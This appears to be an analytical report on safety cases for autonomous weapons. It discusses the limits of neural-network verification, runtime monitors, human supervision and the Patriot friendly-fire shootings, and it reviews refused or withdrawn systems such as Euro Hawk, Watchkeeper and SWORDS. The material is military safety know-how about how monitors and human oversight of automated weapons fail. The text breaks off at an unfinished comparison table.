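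Better methods keep track of how the neurons depend on the same inputs. If the answer is still unclear, they split the problem into cases and check each one. The number of cases can grow exponentially, and memory can also run short. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread a network's weights across two graphics processors to complete a proof on the standard CIFAR-100 ResNet-large test. Each image in that test is 32 pixels square and has 3,072 input values. A high-definition video frame has about 6.2 million, or about 2,000 times as many.

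Other researchers have tried larger networks, and entrants in this year's international competition attempted problems involving VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, though they did not necessarily solve them. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call verifying neural networks "an open problem". They also note that many proof methods assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results. In a borderline case, two computers running the same network can give different answers.

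Proof is more useful for small networks whose inputs are physical measurements. A standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, whose networks take only five inputs, including the other aircraft's distance and speed. Similarly, engineers might prove that a small driving network always brakes when the patrol vehicle is less than 22.5 metres from the fence and heading towards it at 10 m/s.

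They can't do the same for recognition, even with unlimited computing power. To prove that the detector never labels an ambulance as an enemy truck, they would need a mathematical description of every possible picture of an ambulance. With that description, they could recognise ambulances largely without the network.

### Why no simple monitor can check the target

The fence monitor needs only a distance, a speed and a few facts about the brakes. A target monitor would have to determine whether the object is an ambulance, which the learned detector may already have misjudged. A second learned detector could help, but it would need its own evidence and might fail on the same images.

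Simple measurements of weight and position, along with radio tags on friendly forces, can still rule out some wrong targets. But if a civilian fuel lorry's brakes fail and it crashes through the barrier, every measurement matches an attack because only the driver's intentions differ.

The Department of Defense's precepts seem to reflect this difference. Under them, designers are to "prevent" a weapon from firing unintentionally or into its own vehicle, but only to "minimize the potential" for firing on a friendly or unintended target. Another precept allows software to give consent to fire if an operator has set or verified the criteria. A person is then responsible for the criteria, but the software can still be wrong about whether a particular lorry meets them.

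### When the monitor shares a fault

A monitor can also fail because the same fault affects both it and the main controller. Suppose the learned software wrongly heads for the fence on one patrol in 1,000, and the monitor fails on one patrol in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both happen on one patrol in a million. But if both systems use the same position receiver, and an enemy feeds it false signals on one patrol in 10,000, the vehicle could leave the zone about 100 times as often.

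The buried cable is a better choice than a separate receiver because an enemy signal could fool both receivers. The monitor also needs its own power supply and computer. Shared information is easier to overlook than shared hardware. If a surveyor enters the wrong coordinates for the fence and both programs use the same map, the vehicle will drive into the road even though both programs are working as designed. Reviewers should trace every input to the monitor back to its origin, including numbers typed in by hand.

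### Finding a safe state in combat

The switching rule works only if the backup can bring the system to a safe state. A delivery robot can stop, and an aircraft can circle in empty airspace. A missile in its final seconds can do neither, and if it destroys itself, the falling fragments could still hurt people.

In combat, even stopping may be dangerous. A supply truck that halts in an ambush blocks the road for everyone behind it, and a ship's defensive gun that shuts down while a missile is approaching puts the whole crew at risk. According to the Department of Defense's guide, whether a state is safe depends on what the system is doing. "Weapons armed" is a safe state while the system is engaging a target, but not during transport. A monitor that disarms the gun after every fault could therefore move the system out of a safe state. To avoid this, the monitor would have to detect whether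 an attack was under way, which is about as hard to measure as hostility.

A monitor can also disarm a gun when nothing is wrong. If this happened once every 100 hours on each patrol vehicle, a base with ten vehicles running day and night would lose the use of a gun 2.4 times a day on average. Designers can reduce these false alarms by loosening the monitor's limits, but it will then react later to real faults. Tightening the limits makes the system overcautious. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same trade-off for switching rules in general.

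It is often best to plan a safe state for the whole base. If the zones of neighbouring vehicles overlap and sentries can reach the gate within a minute, one vehicle can disarm without leaving a gap. The team can test this by switching vehicles off without warning during exercises. But the plan fails if one jammer disarms all ten vehicles at once, so the base needs some defences that don't depend on the radio link. If the sentries could hold the gate by themselves, disarming every vehicle would be reasonably safe, although the vehicles would then replace fewer soldiers.

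### Which failures the team can bound

For the patrol vehicle, containment works when a simple instrument can measure the limit and a simple action keeps the vehicle within it:

| Failure | Can the team bound it? | What the argument depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle leaves the zone | Yes | An independent position check and worst-case braking figures |
| The gun fires while disarmed | Yes | A separate break in the firing circuit |
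| The gun stays live too long | Yes | An independent timer |
| Bullets leave the zone | Mostly | Accurate heading, earth banks and few hard surfaces |
| The vehicle ignores the guard | Partly | A separate shut-off and a working link |
| The armed gun fires at the wrong object in the zone | No, though the team can limit the number of shots | The learned detector |
| The vehicle fails to fire at an attacker | No | The learned detector and other defences |
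| The vehicle disarms at the wrong moment | Only if something else can take over | Sentries or weapons that don't share the fault |

A monitor can block a bad action by the main software, but it can't take a needed action that the software failed to take, such as responding to an attacker.

The team can best limit the harm from wrong targets by controlling who can enter the zone. If no civilian or friendly vehicle can get in while the gun is armed, a recognition error is much less likely to kill civilians or friendly troops. The fence is then part of the weapon's safety equipment, so the base should treat a hole in it like a broken interlock and keep the gun disarmed until someone repairs it.

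## Whether a human supervisor can be counted as a safeguard

No automatic cut-off can reliably stop the patrol vehicle from firing at the wrong target inside its zone. Teams often rely on a person instead, claiming in the safety case that a guard will watch the screen and stop the vehicle before it makes a serious mistake. US policy requires weapons to allow human judgment over the use of force, but a rule that someone must be able to intervene is not evidence that they will do so in time.

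### Seconds needed and seconds available

Suppose an ambulance driver crashes through the barrier at 15 m/s, about 54 km/h, and the detector labels the ambulance as an enemy truck. The label appears on the guard's screen at once, and the patrol vehicle fires when the ambulance has gone another 60 metres. The guard has 60/15 = 4 seconds to prevent the shot. The times below are assumptions, but a team could measure each of them:

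| Step | What has to happen | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The guard looks up from another screen and sees the alert | 1.5 s |
| Understand | The guard finds the ambulance in the picture and recognises it | 3 s |
| Decide | The guard concludes that stopping the gun is right, although a real attacker would then get in | 1.5 s |
| Act | The guard presses the stop button | 0.5 s |
| Command arrives | The radio and computer pass on the command, and the firing circuit opens | 0.5 s |
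| Total | | 7 s |

The command arrives three seconds too late because the guard needs seven seconds, and a driver at 15 m/s covers the 60 metres in four. To give the guard seven seconds, the patrol vehicle would have to hold its fire while the driver travelled 105 metres, but the zone is only 100 metres across. A faster radio would hardly help, because the equipment takes up only half a second of the total. Slowing the traffic with concrete blocks works better. At 5 m/s, drivers take 12 seconds to cover the 60 metres, which leaves five seconds to spare if the guard was looking the other way.

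Even with enough time, the guard can fail at any step. Suppose the guard notices 90% of mistakes, understands 80% of those and then makes the right decision 95% of the time, and the last two steps each work 99% of the time. The chance of stopping a wrong shot is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 67%. The guard would cut the risk to about a third, which helps but can't make up for a detector that fails ten times too often.

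Long quiet periods make the first step harder. If the base's ten patrol vehicles together make about one wrong decision every three weeks, and three guards share the day in shifts, each guard will see a mistake about once every two months.

The designers can choose what happens when the guard is too slow. The patrol vehicle can wait for approval, in which case a slow guard lets an attacker in, or it can fire unless the guard objects, in which case a slow guard lets it shoot the ambulance. The US Army's Patriot air defence system has both settings. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had by then worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains that an operator must authorise each engagement in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

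### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification request, got no reply and fired, killing both men on board.

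The British board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, that the crew didn't know about. All coalition aircraft used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery didn't have it loaded, and the board thought this made the accident more likely.

The computer had already counted the lack of a reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so asking for identification was not an independent check on it. It had also counted the flight path, using criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery.

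The British board found that the crew had about one minute to decide, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may start from different moments, but the British one probably deserves more weight because the board had the Tornado's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. By the British account, waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it when its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence.

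Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile (Ding, 2024, *Machine Failing*). Nobody was hurt.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted people to take a second look at each target. Units kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April this precaution failed near Karbala, in central Iraq, and a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

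There are two accounts of what went wrong. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives US Central Command's version. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which also recorded it as one. A second battery then made the same mistake. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Patrol vehicles that share target reports could reinforce each other's errors in the same way.

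In Hawley's version, radar interference created a false missile track. The officer directing the battle from the command centre ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. The officer didn't know, or forgot, that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found the jet instead of a ballistic missile.

The accounts disagree on whether the officer meant to fire, but in both, people had a chance to question the track before the launch. They had another chance afterwards, because an operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort it. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command decided no disciplinary action was warranted.

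### What the Army knew and what it changed

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to the 2003 Iraq war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot crews engaged nine enemy missiles, so almost everything in the sky was friendly. The identification system had also performed badly in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a proper fix.

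Hawley's 2007 report is more worrying for a safety case that relies on operators. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets. The people responsible for the system assumed that operators would make up for this, but no one ever tested whether they could. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned against relying on automatic mode.

After the second shooting, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units' operations, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This made another friendly-fire accident much less likely. It also largely took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission, though fortunately no more missiles came.

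The Army later revised the software, added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. The senior British officer who reviewed the inquiry called for a cockpit warning for every kind of identification failure, and for a check of each aircraft's equipment after take-off.

The Army's changes only partly worked. Hawley's team tested the new Patriot software in 2006 and found that friendly-fire mistakes like those of 2003 were still far too common. Hawley wrote in 2017 that these mistakes still happened in tests, particularly when events didn't follow the script. Defense News' *Raytheon’s new Patriot missile software is more first-person shooter, less ‘Pong’* (2018) reported that the operators' displays were only then getting their first new look in decades.

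Ding thinks the main cause goes back to the 1980s, when the contractor left testing and feedback until the software was nearly finished. By then it was too late to build the system around the people who had to supervise it. Ding's explanation fits Hawley's evidence and suggests that a team should test whether the guard can do the job while it can still redesign the screen.

### How far people trust a machine's advice

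Hawley blames the Patriot shootings partly on automation bias, which means relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, means rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias and aversion to algorithms. Participants had to identify aircraft and could get advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those with the most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course on AI could make them worse supervisors.

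For *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had attended university. Each participant practised on five aircraft, then judged ten more as friendly or hostile by the shape of their wings and tails, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which could be wrong, and were allowed to change their answer.

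| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 14% | 23% |

The researchers conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and that military education may help. The second row doesn't measure bias directly, because it includes good and bad advice from both people and machines. The public also did barely better than chance in practice, so they had good reason to accept help. The statistical tests allow for individual differences, but the groups also differed in nationality, training and survey date (2022 for the public, 2025 for the cadets), so it is hard to tell what caused the gap.

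Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". The test was also easier than a guard's job because participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice. The patrol vehicle's guard sees the label "truck" first and may never form a separate opinion.

A team that improves its detector can't assume that the guard will still catch the same share of the remaining mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies.

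### Measuring the guard

A team can test its supervisors by playing recorded mistakes into ordinary shifts and counting how many they stop in time. By the formula for clean trials, a supervisor who stops 30 planted mistakes in a row probably misses fewer than one in ten. The supervisor would have to stop 300 in a row to support a claim of fewer than one in 100.

The planted mistakes must be rare and unannounced, or the team will only measure how a guard performs when expecting them. At one a week, planting 30 mistakes takes about seven months and planting 300 takes nearly six years. The team could combine results from several guards, but a good average might hide one who misses half the mistakes. A team can therefore realistically claim that a guard stops most mistakes, but rarely that a guard stops nearly all of them.

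### Licensing a weapon like a trained sailor

If a human supervisor can't reliably correct the software's decision to fire, the safety case has to show that the software can make that decision well. *Operating itself safely* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, 2025) examines what this means for the Royal Navy. A naval safety case combines the claim that the equipment is "safe to operate" with the claim that trained people "operate safely". For a handgun, design and maintenance certificates support the first claim, and the soldier's training, which includes judging when to pull the trigger, supports the second.

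When software decides to fire, the two statements can no longer be separated, because the judgement is part of the equipment. The engineers who certify equipment don't normally assess judgement, and the authorities that train sailors aren't equipped to check the data used to train a neural network. Peter Spayne, a Royal Navy weapon engineer, and his colleagues therefore propose a third statement, that a weapon is "safe to operate itself safely".

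Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, set out six steps for certifying it:

1. Before buying anything, agree on terms, needs and who will be in charge.
2. Map the setting in which the system will work, including the people and other machines it will meet.
3. Assess the risks, including how well an operator could take control when the system changes mode.
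4. Decide whether to go on, and whether the job needs autonomy at all.
5. Monitor the system during development, training and use.
6. Plan for its disposal and for emergency withdrawal.

At each step, assessors examine everything from single computations to the training data and the effect on local communities. The system first gets interim accreditation for a specific environment. The monitors' findings feed back into the second step. With a long record of safe performance, the system can earn full accreditation, which the authorities may withdraw at any time.

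The paper compares the present arrangement to British roads, where a car needs an inspection certificate and its driver needs a licence. The proposal would in effect give the weapon both. But a driving test can be short because examiners know from millions of earlier drivers how people who pass tend to drive afterwards. Nobody has comparable experience with recognition software.

A weapon with interim accreditation, like a learner driver, needs a supervisor who can take over, but that person may have only four seconds to stop a wrong shot.

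Full accreditation would also need a minimum number of decisions without a mistake, which the proposal does not set. After retraining, the weapon is arguably like a new driver and should go back to its interim licence.

In some ways, a machine is easier to license than a person. Examiners can repeat the same test thousands of times, and every copy of frozen software will have the same strengths and weaknesses. If one of ten identical patrol vehicles shoots an ambulance, the authorities can suspend all ten at once. But all ten would also have the same fault, whereas one careless sailor doesn't make the rest of the crew careless. A court can also punish the sailor, and Spayne and colleagues acknowledge that machines lack this kind of accountability. A licence is a sensible way to limit a weapon's use and withdraw permission, but the authorities need other evidence before they grant one.

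Spayne and colleagues expect that some systems will never pass, and they call it "unviable at this time" to buy systems meant to be autonomous by default. They would treat autonomy as a setting that operators turn up or down, ideally for use in emergencies, such as when an operator is injured. When they presented their model, they were still testing it through interviews with officers, engineers and officials.

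The Navy's regulator has been working on its own approach. In *Navy*, an answer to a parliamentary question, defence minister Pollard (2025) promised that options for regulating maritime autonomy would be ready by April 2026. All the options would use the Royal Navy's special legal freedoms to support the technology.

### The record of supervised weapons

Defenders of supervised weapons can point out that such weapons have protected people for decades. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to a House of Lords committee, Watts notes that British forces have long used automated air defences, including the Phalanx gun. Even in 2003, Patriot did its main job well. The Defense Science Board counted eight certain successes and one probable success against nine ballistic missiles, none of which caused damage or deaths. Hawley accepts that people who try to control each shot may be overwhelmed when many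 missiles arrive at once, and that a highly automatic mode is then necessary.

People also make fatal mistakes without an automatic weapon. In March 2001 a US Navy pilot mistook an observation post in Kuwait for his target and dropped three bombs, killing six people (Rhem, *Pilot Error Caused Bombing Deaths at Kuwaiti Range*, 2001). On the day of the Tornado shooting, a US A-10 attack aircraft fired on American marines in Iraq, partly because of poor communications, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004). In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet and nearly hit another (TWZ, *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*).

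Supervisors can also overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly tracked the airliner as climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. Ding partly blames the display, which didn't indicate whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitude readings in their heads or on paper during combat. An engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s, but his managers turned him down.

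These cases show that human judgement is fallible, but a list of accidents isn't enough to calculate an error rate. Even Patriot's error rate depends on whether it is measured per engagement or per observation. Two of the 11 US engagements in 2003 (18%) hit allied aircraft. But Patriot radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so the chance of a wrong shot per observation may have been tiny. The rate per engagement matters more to an officer about to fire, while a pilot about to take off has more reason to care about the rate per observation.

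The fairest comparison for the patrol vehicle would run the same staged encounters with the software alone, with a guard alone, and with both together. The pair won't necessarily do best, because a guard who trusts the label may stop looking at the picture, and a nervous one may disarm the gun when a real attacker is at the gate.

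## Systems that were refused, restricted or withdrawn on safety grounds

Robots that pick their own targets hardly appear in the public record of refused and withdrawn systems, which consists mainly of surveillance drones, a remote-controlled machine gun, an anti-aircraft gun and some small boats. Their problems included missing paperwork, ice on a sensor and a broken pin. In each case somebody relied on a safety claim that the evidence didn't support.

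### Germany's Euro Hawk

Euro Hawk was a German version of the Global Hawk, an American surveillance drone that flies at about 60,000 feet. It was unarmed and carried only equipment for intercepting radio and radar signals. Northrop Grumman supplied the aircraft, and the European company EADS supplied the sensors. In January 2007 Germany signed a €430 million contract with their joint company to develop the system and deliver the first drone.

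The claim that Euro Hawk could safely share European airspace with other aircraft was unsupported. The drone was meant to fly at 60,000 feet, where there are few airliners, but it had to climb and descend through the traffic below. DW's *Chronicle* (2013) traces the warnings back to 2004, when an EADS employee pointed out that the drone would need an anti-collision system, especially for take-off and landing. Air traffic controllers and the German military gave similar warnings. In 2009 military inspectors complained that the manufacturer had not provided approved construction documents. The defence ministry pressed the inspectors, and one of them eventually carried out the tests for a temporary flight permit.

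By May 2013 the construction documents for about 120 components were still missing. Inspectors need these documents to check how a part can fail and whether the part on the aircraft is the one that engineers tested. Without them, the safety argument had to rest largely on the drone's flights. The Bundestag's *Nutzung des Spionagesystems ISIS und Subventionierung des Rüstungskonzerns EADS* (2014), the government's answer to a parliamentary question, shows that the German test flights crossed only restricted areas, temporarily reserved military airspace and designated test areas. They were therefore poor evidence of how the drone would behave in ordinary traffic.

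In late 2011 the German defence ministry learned that certifying the Euro Hawk drone would cost another €500 million to €600 million. Defence Minister Thomas de Maizière stopped the project in May 2013. No authority had formally refused a certificate, but according to Defense Industry Daily's *RQ-4 Euro Hawk UAV*, German officials doubted that they would get one even if they paid. The minister's other reasons included higher support costs because the United States was phasing out similar drones. In *Germany Cancels Euro Hawk UAV Order*, Pocock (2013) calls certification and airspace integration "key factors" in the decision.

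In a joint statement, the manufacturers called reports of flight-control problems and excessive certification costs inaccurate, and said the whole system had performed flawlessly and safely in every test. According to reports, however, controllers briefly lost contact with the drone on its delivery flight from California, and it left its programmed route. Even a perfect test record would not have been enough for certification, because an aircraft can fly well for years without anyone having the documents to show that it is safe over a city.

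By December 2013 Germany had paid €602.2 million, including €312 million for the aircraft and €287.7 million for the sensors. According to another parliamentary question in the Bundestag, the spending was up to €668 million. The sensors worked, and the ministry began looking for another aircraft to carry them. Technicians removed the drone's radios, satellite receiver and flight control system, and in 2018 Germany planned to sell what was left to Canada.

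The affair also exposed uncertainty over whether the military inspectors had the authority to issue flight permits for the drone. The ministry therefore planned a single military aviation authority with about 400 posts, which would report directly to the country's most senior officer.

Seven years later, Germany dropped a $2.5 billion plan to buy four Tritons, a related drone that is the US Navy's version of the Global Hawk. Officials had concluded that the drones couldn't meet the safety standards for European airspace by 2025, when Germany had to meet a NATO commitment, according to Defense News' *Germany walks away from $2.5 billion purchase* (2020). The price had also risen. Germany chose crewed Bombardier business jets instead. A business jet already has a civil certificate, so engineers mainly have to justify the changes they make to it, and its pilots can look out for other aircraft.

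### Britain's Watchkeeper

Watchkeeper was an unarmed surveillance drone that Thales supplied to the British Army. Its operators couldn't steer it directly. They selected points on a map and the drone flew itself towards them, as The Register's *Two drones, two crashes in two months* (2017) explains. By summer 2019, crashes had wrecked five of the Army's 54 Watchkeepers, according to Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals*.

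A Watchkeeper drone crashed in November 2015 while trying to land at Boscombe Down, a military airfield in Wiltshire. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) investigated the loss. The authority's head then said Watchkeeper should no longer count as an "all-weather" system, because bad weather and software flaws had caused two crashes. Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper all-weather capability ‘not true’* notes that both the Army and Thales described it as all-weather. In safety case terms, the authority's head was narrowing the operating domain after the accidents had shown its limits.

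In February 2017 another Watchkeeper crashed off Wales because ice had formed in its pitot head, the tube that measures airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The flight-control software responded wrongly to the false readings, and the drone stalled. A pilot on board an ordinary aircraft can check a doubtful airspeed reading against the engine power and the angle of the nose. Software can make the same check, but only if its designers expected the sensor to fail in that way.

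The next crash happened in fair weather on 24 March 2017, when a Watchkeeper went into Cardigan Bay 20 minutes into a training flight. The official inquiry is the Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019). According to Morning Star's *IT glitch caused fourth army drone crash near Welsh village, report finds*, the inquiry concluded that a computer failure caused the crash and inadequate training contributed. In June 2018 another Watchkeeper landed beyond its touchdown point and hit a tree near a school in Aberporth.

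Lieutenant General Richard Felton, a former head of the safety authority, saw a wider problem behind the 2017 crashes. According to the defence publisher Janes, he criticised Thales and the Ministry of Defence for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works". He also thought they made too little use of simulation and flight data, and that the system was needlessly complex for its crews. The lack of understanding is more serious than a single fault, because engineers can't list the hazards of a machine they don't understand. This problem arose even though Watchkeeper used conventional flight software, which is much easier to inspect than a neural network.

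The ministry kept Watchkeeper in service despite the crashes. In November 2024 the defence secretary announced its retirement as part of a package of savings, saying newer technology had overtaken it. The programme had cost more than £1 billion.

### The SWORDS robot in Iraq

SWORDS was a small tracked robot with a light machine gun. A soldier drove it and fired the gun by remote control, so it was not an autonomous weapon. The US Army sent three of them to Iraq in 2007. According to *Gun-toting robots*, users had orders to keep the robots behind sandbags in fixed positions, partly because of "involuntary movements".

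In April 2008 Popular Mechanics reported that the Army had pulled the robots off the battlefield almost at once, before they fired a shot. The magazine based this partly on a conference talk by Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat systems, who said the gun had started moving when it wasn't supposed to. Other outlets added to the story as they repeated it. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) described a robot that apparently tried to aim at the soldiers around it.

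Much of this was wrong. *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008) reported, citing the manufacturer, Foster-Miller, and the Army's programme manager, that the robots had never left Iraq. Foster-Miller called the story "an urban legend", according to Gizmodo's *Combat robots not being withdrawn from Iraq*. The company later attributed the uncommanded movements to ordinary faults, such as a loose wire and a broken solder joint, and said testers had found these faults before the robot's safety certification in 2006.

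National Defense's *Armed robots sidelined* gives the most useful version of Fahey's remarks. The turret had moved without a command, and although the gun had never fired by itself, "everybody lost confidence in it". The unsupported claim was that the gun points only where its operator aims it. A turret that moves without a command is a hazard even if the gun doesn't fire, and soldiers who have to walk in front of a loaded gun are right to take it seriously.

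If the repairs worked, the Army could have shown it with a fairly modest test. By the formula for trials with no failures, a claim of fewer than one uncommanded movement in 1,000 hours requires about 3,000 hours without one. Three unloaded robots running day and night would have reached that total in six weeks.

The restriction protected the soldiers but left the robots nearly useless. One person asked National Defense why the Army didn't just put the gun on a tripod if the robot couldn't move. The Army also had no settled tactics for armed ground robots and couldn't develop them until it had enough robots to train with. A unit that never drives its robot collects no evidence that driving it is safe, so a restriction like this can last indefinitely unless somebody plans the tests needed to lift it.

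### The South African gun accident of 2007

On 12 October 2007 a 35mm anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 others during an exercise at Lohatla, South Africa. The gun, an Oerlikon GDF Mk 5, can aim itself with computer assistance, and the accident still comes up in discussions of killer robots.

The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports the account Defence Minister Mosiuoa Lekota gave parliament four days after the accident. Eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, and fired at targets on the ground. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. It then swung all the way to the left and fired a burst along the line of guns. All eight were in manual mode, in which the crew aims the gun and clamps the barrel to stop it moving from side to side. In the other mode, a computer keeps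 the barrel within preset limits.

A board of inquiry under a retired general blamed a mechanical failure. It found a break between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that switches between hand and motor drive (Semono, 2008, *Lekota*). Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had pins snapped by a sideways force. The inquiry also found that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The police agreed that neither software nor human negligence was to blame (Engelbrecht, 2008, *Software acquitted*).

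The broken pin is therefore fairly well established, and the ten sheared pins are strong supporting evidence. It can explain why the gun turned, but the public summaries don't explain what set off the burst or why the clamp failed to hold the barrel. Richard Young, a defence technology executive, told Engelbrecht that the evidence suggested the end-stops were missing. End-stops block the gun from turning outside a set arc and cut its power if it starts to. If he is right, the broken pin started the accident and the missing end-stops allowed it to kill people. Young was sure that somebody had been negligent, which contradicts the board and the police.

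The number of shots is uncertain. Lekota told parliament that one barrel fired 15 to 20 rounds in an eighth of a second. That would be at least 120 rounds a second, but a barrel of this type fires about nine a second. Engelbrecht gives eight shells in two seconds, which is physically possible.

The army took the guns out of use during the inquiry. The board recommended inspections, a safer design, and new operational tests before the army accepted the guns again. The army later ordered nearly $450,000 worth of spares and accessories for them, according to Army Technology, so it evidently meant to keep using them.

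### Drone boats and Anduril's tests in 2025

The US Navy's small drone boats had two accidents in the summer of 2025. In one, during a July test off California, a boat stopped unexpectedly. While officials tried to fix a software problem, another boat hit its side and went over its deck, according to Reuters reporter Jeans. Saronic had built one of the boats and BlackSea Technologies the other. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone-on-drone boat collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the moving boat approaching at high speed, hitting a wave and riding over the stopped one.

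A few weeks earlier, a crewed support boat was towing another BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated, capsizing the boat and throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled the captain out, apparently without serious injury.

One person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on a mixture of software failures and human error, according to a Reuters report carried by the newspaper Dawn. The problems included failed communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The cause is much less certain than in the South African case, because the source is anonymous and the Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, reportedly paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

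The two accidents require different safeguards. A physical switch that cuts the engine's power during towing would have protected the captain, whatever the software did. The collision is harder to prevent. Stopping is usually the safe action for a malfunctioning boat, but it leaves an obstacle in the path of the others in the group. Designers who rely on stopping for safety have to show that nearby boats can detect a stopped boat and steer around it.

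Boats using software from the defence company Anduril had a similar problem that May. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen of them had rejected their commands during a Navy exercise and idled as a precaution, leaving them drifting in the way of other vessels. Sailors warned afterwards that people could die if nobody fixed the problems. The newspaper also reported that a test of Anvil, Anduril's drone for ramming other drones, started a 22-acre fire in Oregon.

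Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of developing weapons. That is fair, since tests are meant to find faults, and none of these incidents amounts to a refused certificate. But there were sailors on the water with the boats, so the tests needed their own safety argument showing that a fault in one boat couldn't endanger the people around it.

### Why Protector passed

Protector is the Royal Air Force's version of the MQ-9B, a large armed drone built by General Atomics. The Aviationist's *Protector RG1 Completes UK Certification Enabling Flights Outside of Restricted Airspace* (2025) reports that it was confined to specially restricted airspace before certification. On 29 April 2025 Britain's Military Aviation Authority gave its design a type certificate. General Atomics' *UK Certifies Protector As First of Its Kind Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2025) reports that the certificate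 covers flight without geographic restrictions, including over populous areas.

The main difference from Euro Hawk is that Protector's designers had a standard to work to. NATO's STANAG 4671 sets airworthiness requirements for large uncrewed aircraft that fly outside reserved airspace. General Atomics designed the MQ-9B to meet it, and added protection against lightning and icing. Its engineers could therefore produce the evidence for each requirement as they designed and tested each part. Germany tried to collect the evidence for an aircraft another country had already designed for its own use, and had signed the contract before finding out whether the documents existed.

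The British regulator was also well placed to insist on evidence because it was independent of the project team and had authority over the approval. Germany's inspectors, by contrast, worked under pressure from a ministry that wanted its drone to fly.

Certifying Protector also required a narrower safety claim than certifying the patrol vehicle would. A crew on the ground flies it and decides what to attack, so the certificate didn't depend on evidence that software can tell a truck from an ambulance. Airworthiness engineers know how wings, engines and control links fail, and the NATO standard reflects that experience. No comparable standard exists for learned target recognition.

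Approval is a prediction that Protector will fly safely, and much of the public account comes from the manufacturer. Protector's safety record over the next few years will be better evidence. Watchkeeper had also received approval to fly before most of its crashes.

### The causes compared

The table sorts the cases by cause. Some appear more than once because an accident often requires both a fault and a missing safeguard.

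| Cause | Main cause in | Contributing cause in |
|---|---|---|
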